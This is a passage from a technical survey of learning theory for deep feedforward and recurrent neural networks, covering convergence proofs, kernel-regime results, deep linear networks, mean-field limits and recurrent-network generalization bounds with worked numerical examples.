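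where the vector b_ℓ measures how strongly the output responds to each neuron in layer ℓ. The layer's input h_(ℓ−1) depends on all the layers below, and b_ℓ depends on all the layers above. Both change while the layer is learning, so a layer may fit features that later shift underneath it. The existing proofs control this by keeping all changes small, removing the nonlinearity, making the layers infinitely wide, or assuming that higher levels of the target contribute much less than lower ones.

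### Fitting any training set

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that gradient descent can fit any training set whose inputs have length 1 and lie at least δ apart. The network can have any number of ReLU layers, and its width must exceed a polynomial in the number of examples N, the depth L and 1/δ. The number of steps needed to reach training loss ε is a polynomial in N and L multiplied by log(1/ε)/δ². They also proved versions for SGD, convolutional networks and residual networks.

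The main danger is that small changes could grow exponentially with depth. The starting weights have variance 2/m, so each weight matrix doubles the squared length of a signal and the ReLU then removes about half, which keeps the signal's length at about 1 in every layer. But a single layer can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, and multiplying this bound over 20 layers gives about a million. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the true factor is only of order √L, and √20 is about 4.5.

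They then show that if no weight matrix moves far, few neurons switch on or off and each layer's output barely changes. These two facts depend on each other in every layer, so the proof must establish them together without letting the constants multiply across layers. Close to the starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant times δm/N² times the loss. This region therefore contains no saddle point or bad local minimum where training could stop.

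In the same month, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for smooth activations and the squared loss. The proof extends the eigenvalue argument for two-layer networks, using a matrix with one term per layer. The width bound grows exponentially with depth for ordinary networks but is about N⁴L² for residual networks, omitting factors that depend on the data.

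Their residual network scales each layer's correction by c/L, for a constant c below 1. If each layer can amplify a change by at most 1 + c/L, the L layers together amplify it by less than e^c. With c = 0.5 and 100 layers, the bound is about 1.65. Without the factor 1/L, it would be 1.5^100, about 4 × 10^17.

Du and colleagues concluded that residual connections have an exponential advantage. Allen-Zhu and colleagues dispute this, because their own bound for ordinary ReLU networks is polynomial in depth. They add that the smallest eigenvalue in Du and colleagues' proof may depend exponentially on depth. Du and colleagues, however, put the polynomial bound at about N^30 L^30 for N examples and L layers. For 1,000 examples and 10 layers, that is 10^120, compared with 10^14 for their residual network. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi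 and Huang (2019) reduced the requirement to a number of weights that grows linearly with the number of examples, and proved that this rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

More recently, Oberweis and Cayci proved that the expected excess loss falls exponentially in noisy training near initialization, and their theorem also covers deep networks with smooth activations. It assumes a loss that is strongly convex in the predictions, such as the squared loss, a tangent kernel that is positive definite on the training inputs, and a network that starts with zero output. The proof also requires the noise to vanish as the network fits the examples, and it uses a bound on the curvature of the loss that holds for sufficiently wide networks.

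None of these training-loss guarantees shows that depth helps on new data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that in their setting the network behaves like its neural tangent kernel, so it should generalize at least as well as that kernel. Whether depth helps in this regime therefore depends on whether a deep network's kernel is better than a shallow one's.

### Why the deep kernel is no richer

In the kernel regime, deep fully connected ReLU networks have essentially the same approximation properties as shallow ones, as Bietti and Bach (2020) proved in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. They consider inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, where the kernel depends only on the inner product u = x·x′ and can be written κ(u). Its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves, and their degree k plays the role of frequency.

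Let μ_k be the eigenvalue at degree k. A function with coefficients a_(k,j) on the harmonics belongs to the kernel's function space if the sum of a_(k,j)²/μ_k is finite. If the eigenvalues decay fast, the space therefore contains only smooth functions. Two kernels whose eigenvalues decay at the same rate have function spaces that contain the same functions.

The decay rate depends on how smooth κ is at u = 1 and u = −1. Suppose that near u = 1

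κ(1 − t) = polynomial in t + c t^ν + smaller terms,

where ν is not a whole number, and that a similar expansion with the same ν holds near −1. Then μ_k decays like k^(−d−2ν+1), apart from cases where the two ends cancel. This resembles Fourier series, in which a kink in a function produces slowly decaying high frequencies.

ReLU networks use two basic kernel functions, one for the neurons' outputs and one for their on/off patterns:

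κ_1(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + 0.30 t^(3/2) and κ_0(1 − t) ≈ 1 − 0.45 t^(1/2).

Adding a layer means applying κ_1 to the previous layer's kernel. To see the effect, write κ_1(1 − t) as 1 − s, with s = t − 0.30 t^(3/2). A second application gives

κ_1(1 − s) ≈ 1 − s + 0.30 s^(3/2) ≈ 1 − t + 0.60 t^(3/2).

The coefficient doubles, but the exponent is still 3/2. The tangent kernel also contains κ_0 applied to the previous layer's kernel, and since s is close to t, this term still behaves like t^(1/2). The tangent kernel therefore has ν = ½ and eigenvalues of order k^(−d) at every depth, so in 10 dimensions, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by about 1,000.

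Without a bias, the eigenvalues of a two-layer kernel are zero at every other degree k once k is large enough. Adding a bias that starts at zero fixes this small defect.

Bietti and Bach also tested the kernels on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 50,000 training examples. The tangent kernels of networks with two, three, four and five layers had test accuracies of 98.49%, 98.53%, 98.49% and 98.46%.

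The result depends on the activation. With a step function, which outputs 0 or 1, each layer applies κ_0 again and halves the exponent, from ½ to ¼ to ⅛. The eigenvalues then decay more slowly, and the function space grows with depth. But a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the inner layers. The theorem also does not cover convolutional kernels, for which depth may still help.

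### Deep linear networks

Removing the activation leaves f(x) = W_h ⋯ W_2 W_1 x, with h weight matrices. If the hidden layers are wide enough, this network can represent the same functions as a single matrix. Depth still changes how the network learns, because the loss is no longer convex in the weights.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys known results for the squared loss. Every local minimum is global, and every other stationary point is a saddle. Gradient flow always converges to a stationary point. It also conserves the difference W_i W_iᵀ − W_(i+1)ᵀ W_(i+1) between neighbouring layers, so layers that start balanced stay balanced.

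The simplest example has one weight per layer and a target map y = x. If all h weights start at the same value u, they stay equal, and gradient flow gives

du/dt = u^(h−1)(1 − u^h).

The network's learned slope is p = u^h. The factor u^(h−1) comes from the other layers, since changing one weight has little effect on the output while all the others are small. The table shows the time p takes to reach three levels when every weight starts at 0.1.

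| Number of layers h | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

With four layers, p spends more than 96% of the time it takes to reach 0.9 below 0.1, then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in under two time units. With h ≥ 3 layers, the delay before this climb is roughly 1/((h − 2)u^(h−2)), where u is the starting value. With ten layers and the same u, the delay would be about 12 million units. Starting u closer to 1 removes most of the delay.

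The slow start comes from the saddle where all the weights are zero. With two layers, the loss curves downwards there in some direction, which lets training escape, but with three or more layers the curvature there is zero in every direction. Wendin and Altafini note that the general theorems on how gradient methods avoid saddles may not apply to such points.

Real data has several input-output directions of different strengths, given by the singular values of the best linear map. If the starting weights are suitably aligned, each direction follows its own copy of the scalar equation. With three layers and starting weights of 0.1, a direction of strength 1 is half learned at time 9.1, and a direction of strength ½ is half learned at time 17.8. At time 13 the network has learned the first almost completely and about 4% of the second. The loss therefore falls in steps, and stopping training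 early tends to produce a map with few active directions. If training continues until the loss reaches zero, the network computes the same map as ordinary linear regression.

### Infinitely wide layers

Mean-field theory keeps the nonlinearity and lets the features change during training. Each layer averages over its m neurons, dividing their sum by m instead of √m, so a neuron has to move a fixed distance to affect the output, however wide the network is. As m goes to infinity, training can be described by equations for the whole population of neurons.

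If a deep network's starting weights are independent, averages over a very wide layer are almost the same for every neuron in the next layer, so the neurons in a middle layer all compute the same function. Nguyen and Pham showed in their work on multilayer mean-field limits that this happens in networks with four or more layers. Their convergence theorem for arbitrary depth therefore starts from specially correlated weights, while independent weights are enough for two and three layers.

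The argument requires the first-layer weights to be varied enough that their neurons can together approximate any function, and it shows that training preserves this variety. It also assumes that the weights converge. If they do, the remaining error cannot be correlated with any available neuron, so it must be zero. The argument does not bound how long training takes or establish how wide a finite network must be to follow the limit for that long. Du and colleagues note that even for two layers, mean-field results may require exponentially many neurons.

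### A target with many quadratic levels

The most detailed theorem about joint training at growing depth is the one by Allen-Zhu and Li on backward feature correction. Their target function stacks quadratic functions. The first level consists of the squares of the input coordinates, with their means subtracted. Each higher level takes linear combinations of earlier levels and squares them, so level ℓ has degree 2^ℓ. The target is

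f*(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · (sum of the features at level ℓ), for ℓ from 2 to L.

The theorem requires α_(ℓ+1) to be much smaller than α_ℓ, a condition Allen-Zhu and Li call the information gap. The number of features must also shrink quickly from level to level, and the weight matrices must be well conditioned. Skip links must connect some levels directly to much earlier ones. The inputs can be Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians.

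The trained network has the same layered form as the target network but more neurons. It reaches any root-mean-square error ε with a number of examples and a running time polynomial in d/ε. Any kernel method needs about d^(2^(L−1)) examples, or 10^16 for d = 100 and L = 4. Depth therefore lets the network learn a high-degree polynomial as a composition of quadratic ones.

The depth can grow with the input dimension d, but only more slowly than log log d. When d is one million, log₂ log₂ d is about 4.3, and it reaches 10 only at d = 2^1024.

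### How higher layers correct lower ones

A small example shows why the layers have to learn together:

f*(x) = x_1⁴ + x_2⁴ + α[(x_1⁴ + x_3)² + (x_2⁴ + x_4)²].

The lower trainable layer can produce polynomials of degree 4, and the upper one can square combinations of these. Ideally, the lower layer would learn x_1⁴ and x_2⁴ and pass them to the upper layer, but this can go wrong in two ways.

First, the lower layer may learn the right sum from the wrong parts. For example,

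(x_1² + 2x_2²)²/5 + (2x_1² − x_2²)²/5 = x_1⁴ + x_2⁴,

but the upper layer cannot build the remaining terms from these two features. Extra neurons solve this. With many random neurons, the lower layer learns a varied collection of features (ax_1² + bx_2²)², and three of them are typically enough to recover x_1⁴ and x_2⁴ separately. Overparameterization here serves to give the next layer better features, whereas in the near-initialization proofs its purpose was to make training easier.

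The second problem is overfitting to the upper level. The term multiplied by α partly resembles a polynomial of degree 4, so the lower layer tries to imitate it. For some input distributions it may learn

(x_1² + αx_3²)² + (x_2² + αx_4²)²,

which is off by an amount of order α. No number of extra neurons fixes this, because it is the best fit that a polynomial of degree 4 can give.

Freezing the lower layer at this point would leave its error in place. If both layers keep training, the upper layer builds its own term from the slightly wrong features, but α multiplies that term, so the result is off by only order α². The upper layer now fits nearly all of the signal that had caused the lower layer's error, so that error also falls to order α². Each further round reduces it by another factor of α. With α = 0.1, the error goes from about 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001.

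The general theorem bounds the error of the features at level ℓ′ when only the first ℓ levels are in training. Up to constants, the squared error is at most

(α_(ℓ+1)² + ε²)/α_(ℓ′)²,

where ε is now the current prediction error. Suppose that α_2 = 1, α_3 = 0.1 and α_4 = 0.01, and that ε is negligible. Training only level 2 leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in its features, and adding level 3 reduces this to about 0.0001. The bound holds along the path that training follows. Other networks with equally low loss can have quite different features.

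Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When they trained the first nine layers alone, froze them, and then trained the rest, test accuracy was 69.8%. Training all the layers together gave 79.3%. The correction to the first nine layers was small, with an average correlation of 0.965 between their weights before and after it. Their correlation with the random starting weights was only 0.051, so the network was far from the near-initialization regime.

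### How special the algorithm is

Every layer that has entered training keeps learning until the end, but the algorithm is not plain SGD:

- It adds layers in stages, each time the training objective falls below a set threshold.
- Each layer has a wide set of weights that does the learning and a narrow set that passes features upwards. Extra penalties keep the two sets consistent.
- A matrix decomposition provides the starting values of each narrow set.
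- The activation z² levels off at large values during training, and small random noise helps the weights leave saddle points.
- A grid search finds the sizes α_ℓ and the pattern of skip links.

Allen-Zhu and Li say that these changes mainly simplify the proof, and that in their experiments adding layers in stages performed almost the same as training all of them from the start. But the theorem covers only the modified algorithm. They also give weaker support for the claim that joint training is necessary than for the claim that it works. They prove lower bounds for kernel methods and for certain two-layer networks, but for layerwise training they offer only the example and the experiments, and say they know of no other simple algorithm that succeeds.

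Ren and colleagues say a highly specialized algorithm is needed because the clean signal, one of their three conditions for chaining layers, is missing. As of June 2026, they still described learning guarantees for more than three layers as rare outside the kernel and mean-field regimes. Many existing guarantees depend on heavily modified training or on labels for the intermediate steps.

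## Recurrent networks and what their theorems assume

A recurrent network reads a sequence of tokens x_1, ..., x_L one at a time. It keeps a vector of m neurons, the hidden state, and updates it at every step with the same weights:

h_ℓ = σ(W h_(ℓ−1) + A x_ℓ), with output y_ℓ = B h_ℓ.

The matrix W feeds the previous state back in, A reads the new token, and B produces the output. Unrolled over the whole sequence, the network is a deep network whose L layers all share W. The near-initialization proofs for deep networks do not directly apply, because they rely on each layer having its own independent random weights.

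### One matrix at every step

In a deep network with separate weights, a 1% change to one layer's weights changes the output by about 1%. A recurrent network uses the same W at every step, so the effects of a change to W can compound. In the simplest case, with one neuron, no activation and no new input, the state after L steps is w^L h_0. For L = 100, raising w from 1 to 1.01 multiplies the final state by 2.7. With w = 1.1 the state grows about 14,000-fold, and with w = 0.9 it shrinks to 0.003% of its starting value. Gradients pass backwards through the same repeated products, so they can also explode or vanish.

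Sharing weights also makes the output a more complicated function of them. In a two-layer network, each neuron's input is linear in its own weights, so only the activation makes its output nonlinear in them. A recurrent neuron also receives earlier outputs that depend on the same weights, as Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024) explain in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Showing that a wide recurrent network is nearly linear in its weights therefore requires a new proof.

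Finally, the same matrix has to process an input differently depending on its position. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of "Juventus beats Barcelona" and "Barcelona beats Juventus", which contain the same words but have opposite meanings. The network applies the same operation to "Juventus" in both sentences and receives no position number.

### Typical and worst-case growth

As in feedforward networks, starting weights with variance 2/m keep the length of a typical signal steady, because W doubles its squared length and the ReLU halves it. The operator norm of one step, which is the largest factor by which the step can stretch any vector, is greater than 1. In *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) estimate that W can stretch some vectors by a factor of 2 and that the ReLU reduces this to √2. The estimate is rough, and random-matrix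 theory gives about 2.4 for the full step, but with any value above 1, a bound that multiplies the norms grows exponentially with the number of steps. With √2, the bound after 100 steps is 2^50, or about 10^15.

Smaller starting weights do not solve the problem. Dividing W by √2 reduces the estimated norm to 1, but a typical signal then shrinks by a factor of √2 at every step, to about 10^−15 of its original length after 100 steps.

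Earlier bounds on the number of examples a recurrent network needs grew exponentially with L whenever the operator norm exceeded 1. A penalty could force the norm below 1, but Allen-Zhu and Li point out that nobody had shown that SGD would still reach a low training loss with the penalty.

### Fitting any set of training sequences

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song avoided the worst-case bound. They assume n training sequences whose first tokens have length 1 and lie at least δ apart, with a target output at every step. Gradient descent or SGD on W alone, with A and B fixed at their random values, reaches any training loss ε. The theorem requires the width to exceed a polynomial in n, L, 1/δ, log(1/ε) and the output dimension. The number of steps is log(1/ε)/δ² times a polynomial in n, L and the output dimension.

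The condition on the first tokens is partly unavoidable. If two sequences agree on their first ten tokens but have different targets at step 5, no network of this kind can fit both. If the targets agreed until the sequences diverged, the condition could be weaker, but the proof would be longer.

The main difficulty is that h_1 already depends on W, so at the second step W no longer acts on a fixed vector. The proof splits each hidden state into two parts:

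- The part outside the span of all earlier hidden states. W has not yet acted in this direction, so its effect there is a fresh Gaussian vector.
- The part inside that span. Here W offers no new randomness, but the span has at most nL dimensions, which is 100,000 for 1,000 sequences of length 100.

If m is much larger than nL, one step nearly preserves the length of every vector in such a small subspace at once. The error is at most a factor of 1 + 1/(10L) per step, which compounds to less than 1.11 over the whole sequence. Some vectors still grow quickly, but the hidden states do not come near them. The hidden state's length stays between ½ and a constant multiple of L, and the growth with L comes only from the new tokens.

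Controlling the gradient requires a bound on long products of W and the on/off patterns. Such a product increases the length of a fixed vector by at most a constant factor, except with very small probability. That probability is small enough for the bound to hold simultaneously for all vectors with at most m/L³ nonzero entries. Any other vector can be split into L³ such vectors, so its length grows by a factor of at most order L³. For L = 100 that is a million, ignoring constants, instead of 10^15. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song conjecture that the true factor is a constant.

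They also have to show that small weight changes have only small effects, even though the changed weights are applied at every step. During training, W moves by about 1/√m, up to polynomial factors, and this changes each hidden state by a similar amount. At most about m^(2/3) neurons switch on or off. The effect of these switches on later states is the sum of a vector of length about m^(−2/3) and a remainder whose entries are all at most about 1/m. The vector is smaller than the original change by a factor of m^(1/6), which is enough to offset all the factors that are polynomial in L. At m = 10^18, for example, m^(1/6) is 1,000.

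This theorem holds for any targets, including random ones, so it shows that a recurrent network can memorize but not that it can predict. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song argue that memorization is interesting in its own right because many uses of recurrent networks involve memory. For example, the network has to learn to map token 3 to output 7 without destroying the other mappings stored in the same matrix.

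### Learning sums of functions of single tokens

Allen-Zhu and Li added a guarantee on new data. They again train only W, now with plain SGD on one example at a time. Each token x_i has length 1, and output number s at step j is, exactly or approximately,

F*_(j,s)(x) = Σ_i Σ_r Φ_(i→j,r,s)(w*_(i→j,r,s)·x_i), for i < j and r from 1 to p.

Each Φ is a smooth function with Φ(0) = 0, and each w* is a vector of length 1. Both can differ for every pair of input and output positions. For instance, the output at step 7 could be a cubic function of token 3 plus a sine of token 5, while the output at step 8 uses different functions. The class includes targets that apply smooth two-layer networks to each earlier token separately and add up the results.

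The sum allows no interaction between tokens. Suppose the first and third tokens carry signs a and b, and the target is their product ab. If the signs are random and independent, every sum u(a) + v(b) is uncorrelated with ab, so no member of the class does better than a constant prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li note that many applications need functions that adapt to the values of earlier tokens as well as their positions, and they suggest studying gated networks such as the LSTM.

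Before the network reads the tokens, the theorem multiplies them by a tiny number ε_x and places a starting token of length 1 in front. Apart from small random errors, the hidden state then has length

√(1 + (ℓ − 1)ε_x²)

at step ℓ. For ε_x = 0.01 and 100 steps this is at most 1.005. The starting token therefore determines almost the whole state, and the data change it only slightly.

Let C be the complexity of the functions Φ, measured in a way that depends on L. If the width exceeds a polynomial in C and 1/ε, then

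T = p²C²/ε² × a polynomial in L and the output dimension

steps bring the test loss, averaged over training, to at most OPT + ε. The number of examples is at most T and otherwise depends on the width only through log m. This was the first proof that SGD on a recurrent network learns a non-trivial target class on new data.

The generalization part holds because the network is nearly linear in the change to W in a small region around its starting weights, and the size of its gradient there is polynomial in L. The Rademacher complexity is therefore also polynomial in L, even though the operator norm of W exceeds 1.

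### How the network tells positions apart

Neuron k switches on at step i if

w_k·h_(i−1) + a_k·(ε_x x_i) ≥ 0,

where w_k and a_k are its rows of W and A. The first term is typically about 1/ε_x times larger than the second. For ε_x = 0.001, the hidden state therefore nearly always decides whether the neuron is on, and the token matters only if w_k·h_(i−1) happens to be close to zero.

The proof uses these rare neurons. It first runs the network on a blank sequence, which produces hidden states h⁰_1, h⁰_2, ... that do not depend on the data. For position i, it selects the neurons with

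|w_k·h⁰_(i−1)| ≤ ε_c/√m

for a tiny ε_c. With ε_c = 0.0001, about 56 neurons per million qualify. Real hidden states stay close to the blank ones because the tokens are so small, so token i largely controls whether the selected neurons are on at step i.

Hidden states at different steps point in sufficiently different directions, even if the network reads the same token twice. A neuron selected for position i therefore usually receives a large input from the hidden state at another step i′, and the token there has almost no influence. The neuron's average contribution at that step is close to Φ(0), which is zero by assumption. Each position has its own small group of sensitive neurons, so one matrix can hold a separate function for each position.

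The construction moves the weights w_k of the selected neurons along h⁰_(i−1). When one of these neurons is on, its output changes by nearly the same amount for every sequence, since h_(i−1) is close to h⁰_(i−1). Averaging over neurons that switch on at different places then gives the smooth function Φ, as in the two-layer proof.

Training must also be able to change one output without much affecting the others. This is possible because a weight change affects each output through a long product of matrices from the later steps, and the products for two different outputs are almost uncorrelated. Their normalized inner product is of order m^(−1/4), ignoring factors that depend on L and the output dimension. For a trillion neurons, m^(−1/4) is 0.001.

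### What longer sequences cost

Each earlier token has shifted the hidden state by about ε_x from the blank state. These shifts point in different directions, so their combined length can reach about ε_x√L after L steps. For a neuron selected for token i, they act as noise up to √L times larger than the signal from token i.

The Hermite identity shows how much larger the weight changes must be to compensate for the noise. If the noise is s times as large as the signal, the correlation between the neuron's total input and the component of a_k along w* falls by a factor of √(1 + s²), and the degree-3 part of the average falls by the cube of that factor. In the two-layer construction for z³, the bias acted as noise with s = 1, and the weight changes contained the constant 7.09. With s = 10, which corresponds to L = 100, the constant becomes about 2,540.

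In the theorem, this growth appears as a radius R in the complexity measure of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which multiplies the i-th Taylor coefficient by R^i. R is 1 in the two-layer theorem and √L in the recurrent theorem. For a cubic target at L = 100, R³ is 1,000, so the factor C² in the step count is 10^6 times its value at R = 1. For degree k, C² increases by a factor of L^k, in addition to the theorem's other polynomial factors in L.

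Functions with infinite Taylor series have higher complexity. For e^z − 1, sin z and tanh z, it is L^(O(log(1/ε))), which Allen-Zhu and Li call almost polynomial. With L = 100, ε = 0.01 and every hidden constant set to 1, this is about 1.6 × 10^9.

The absolute numbers are far beyond those of any real training run. For one cubic term at L = 100, the theorem applies only when the error ε is below about 10^−8 divided by a further polynomial in L and the output dimension. If the constant is 10^4, as the complexity measure suggests, p²C²/ε² is about 4 × 10^50 at ε = 10^−9.

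### Functions of several tokens

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider it unrealistic that ε_x has to shrink as the target becomes more complex, and their theorem removes this condition. They still initialize the entries of A with variance 2/(L³m) instead of 2/m, so at L = 100 the tokens enter at a thousandth of the standard scale, but this scale depends only on the sequence length L.

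The task is classification with labels +1 and −1 at the end of the sequence, and SGD again trains only W. Some target F* must satisfy y F*(x) ≥ 1 on every example, so the labels contain no noise and no input lies close to the boundary between the classes. If the smallest value of |F*| is 0.01 instead, one can multiply F* by 100, but this multiplies the number of examples needed by up to 10,000. After n steps on n examples, the average misclassification rate is at most about C²/n, where C is now their complexity measure. Halving this bound takes twice as many examples. In Allen-Zhu and Li's result, which also covers noisy labels, the leading term of the step count grows fourfold when the error is halved.

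For sums of functions of single tokens, the complexity again uses radius √L when all tokens have equal length. At L = 100, a single cubic term has C of about 3 × 10^10, which gives roughly 10^23 examples for an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem also covers targets that depend on N tokens jointly,

F*(x) = Σ_r ψ_r(β_r·[x_(l_1), ..., x_(l_N)]),

where the brackets join N tokens into one long vector, up to normalisation. Take ψ(z) = z² and two tokens. The square (u·x_3 + v·x_90)² contains the product 2(u·x_3)(v·x_90), which no sum of single-token functions can express.

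Wang and colleagues give the complexity as the smaller of two formulas, one exponential in N and the other exponential in the gap between the first and last relevant tokens. The table shows both for the squared function of two tokens at L = 100. The tokens have equal length, and the constant in the first formula is set to 100, the smallest value the theorem covers.

| Gap between the two tokens | Formula exponential in N | Formula exponential in the gap |
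|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 11 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 12 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 87 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^61 |

The gap formula gives a smaller bound when the tokens are close together. From a gap of 12 onwards, the other formula applies instead, and the distance no longer matters. For ten tokens spread over the whole sequence, neither formula gives a useful bound, since the first already contains a factor of 10^50.

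Allen-Zhu and Li's construction cannot produce these interactions because it treats the route from each token to the output as the same for every sequence. Products between positions arise because that route depends on the other tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the tangent kernel directly. One factor in this kernel measures how similar the routes are for two sequences. They show that this factor falls only polynomially with the number of steps L, to no less than about 1/L⁴, or 10^−8 after 100 steps. A simple estimate would instead halve it at every step, to 2^−100. The factor falls slowly because the hidden states of long sequences end up pointing in nearly the same direction, so most neurons that are on for one sequence are also on for another.

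### Comparing the theorems

Both recurrent learning theorems are distribution-free, like the feedforward theorems of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, so tokens can be dependent, repetitive or far from Gaussian. The tiny inputs do not restrict the data either, because multiplying every token by ε_x is equivalent to multiplying A by ε_x. The margin in the theorem of Wang and colleagues comes closest to a condition on the inputs.

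The theorems require the network to start with unusually small input weights, and the target to be additive or to depend jointly on only a few tokens or on neighbouring tokens. The resources needed for learning grow as a power of L, and the exponent increases with the degree of the target.

| | Two layers, Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Three layers, Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Recurrent, Allen-Zhu and Li | Recurrent, Wang and colleagues |
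|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any distribution, length 1 | Any distribution, length 1 | Any distribution of sequences; tokens shrunk to ε_x | Any distribution of sequences with bounded tokens; A starts small |
| Target | Smooth function times linear function, summed | Smooth function of a small network times a second small network, summed | Smooth functions of single earlier tokens, summed | Smooth functions of one token or of N tokens jointly, summed |
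| Labels | Any; OPT + ε | Any; (1 + γ)OPT + ε | Any; OPT + ε | ±1 with a margin |
| Trained weights | Hidden layer | Both hidden layers | W only | W only |
| Algorithm | SGD | SGD with noise, random signs, a regularizer and shrinking | SGD | SGD |
| Dependence on L | None | None | Polynomial for polynomial targets, otherwise L^(O(log(1/ε))) | Similar, with a further factor exponential in N or in the gap |

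### Narrower networks and the memory cutoff

*The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves that recurrent networks, like feedforward ones, have a fixed tangent kernel in the limit of infinite width, both at initialization and after training. *Kernel Limit for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) derives a kernel limit for a network trained online, while it reads a single long data stream whose averages converge over time.

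Cayci and Eryilmaz prove a theorem in which the width a finite network needs grows only with log n, where n is the number of examples. They say that the width in the theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song grows with n raised to a power as high as 100. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples doubles log n but multiplies n^100 by 10^300.

They achieve this by assuming more about the targets. The labels must come exactly from a function that the infinitely wide network can represent with bounded weight changes, so the network never has to memorize arbitrary labels. The recurrent matrix is diagonal, so each neuron feeds back only into itself, and the activation is smooth and bounded, like tanh. Their algorithm also pulls each weight back whenever it moves more than a set multiple of 1/√m from its start. Reaching a training loss of ε then takes a width and a number of steps of order 1/ε², or 1/ε³ without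 the pull-back, while the older theorem needs only log(1/ε) steps. Both theorems bound the training loss, not the loss on new sequences.

The width and the number of steps also depend on how much the network remembers. Let α be the size of the starting recurrent weights and σ_1 the steepest slope of the activation, which is 1 for tanh. An input from k steps ago can affect a neuron by at most about (ασ_1)^k, and the bounds contain sums of these terms over the sequence. For tanh and 100 steps,

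- α = 0.9 gives a sum of about 10, and it would stay below 10 for any length;
- α = 1.1 gives a sum of about 138,000, and it grows exponentially with length.

The cutoff lies at α = 1/σ_1. Below it, the bounds are polynomial in the sequence length, but the influence of an input fades quickly. With α = 0.9, it falls to at most about 0.5% after 50 steps. Above the cutoff, longer memory is possible, but the bounds become exponential. The recurrent weights barely move in training, so their starting values fix the network's memory, and the theorem does not cover networks that learn longer time scales.

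Theory can also cover training far from initialization, but with weaker guarantees. *Global Optimality of Elman-type RNN in the Mean-Field Regime* (2023) extends mean-field theory to shared weights, which lets the hidden weights move far enough to learn features. It proves that the fixed points of training are optimal for infinitely wide networks, given infinite training time and a sufficiently expressive starting network. Feedback makes the expressiveness condition harder to meet than in a three-layer feedforward network.

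Every learning theorem above also fixes the sequence length in advance. Suppose a network without an activation computes

y_t = g_0 x_t + g_1 x_(t−1) + g_2 x_(t−2) + ...

Training on sequences of length 10 can determine the coefficients g_0 to g_9 but gives no information about g_10. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) studies networks whose hidden state is large enough to store the whole training sequence. If the training inputs are also varied enough, all solutions with the lowest training loss have the same coefficients within the training length, but some predict much better than others on longer sequences.

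## How recurrent networks learn long time scales

In the theorems that keep a recurrent network's weights near initialization, the network has roughly the memory that its random starting weights give it. To learn a task that needs a longer memory, training must change the recurrent matrix substantially. Most results on such training concern networks without an activation function, and several describe how the weights change but do not bound the error on new sequences.

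### Linear systems with well-behaved gradients

Hardt, Ma and Recht (2016), in *Gradient Descent Learns Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied the system

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B x_t, y_t = C h_t + D x_t + noise,

with one input and one output number per step and a hidden state of n numbers. The learner sees N pairs of input and output sequences of length T, but never the hidden state. The expected squared error is non-convex in A, because an input from k steps ago reaches the output through A^(k−1).

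They write A in a standard form with only n free numbers a_1, ..., a_n, and assume that the polynomial

q(z) = 1 + a_1 z + ... + a_n z^n

has a real part larger than the absolute value of its imaginary part at every complex z of length 1.

The reason for this condition appears when the input is a sine wave. A linear system turns it into another sine wave with a different height and phase, and the transfer function G gives that change at each frequency. G is a ratio of two polynomials, s/p, whose coefficients are the trainable weights. Apart from the D term and the effect of finite length, the expected error adds up |Ĝ − G|² over all frequencies, where hats mark the trained system. At each frequency, the component of the gradient that points away from the true weights is

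2 Re(p/p̂) |Ĝ − G|².

This is positive whenever p and p̂ are less than 90° apart in the complex plane. The condition keeps q within 45° of the positive real axis for both systems, and p/p̂ equals the corresponding ratio of the q polynomials, so the angle between p and p̂ stays below 90°. Moving against the gradient therefore always brings the weights closer to the true ones. After each SGD step, the algorithm projects the a_i back onto the set that meets the condition.

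With one hidden number, h_(t+1) = a h_t + x_t, the condition requires |a| < 0.707, so an input loses at least 97% of its influence within ten steps. Adding hidden numbers allows longer memory. If a = 0.99, multiplying q(z) = 1 − 0.99z by 1 + 0.99z + ... + (0.99z)^34 gives 1 − 0.70z^35, which meets the condition. A system with 35 hidden numbers can therefore compute the same outputs and have a well-behaved loss. Hardt and colleagues show that a state larger by a constant factor is generally enough if the roots of the characteristic polynomial are not degenerate.

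The theorem bounds the expected error on new sequences. Up to constants, it exceeds the best possible error by at most

n²/N + √((n⁵ + σ²n³)/(TN)),

where σ² is the variance of the output noise. For n = 10, σ = 1, T = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is about 0.03. The inputs must be uncorrelated over time, and the network must be linear.

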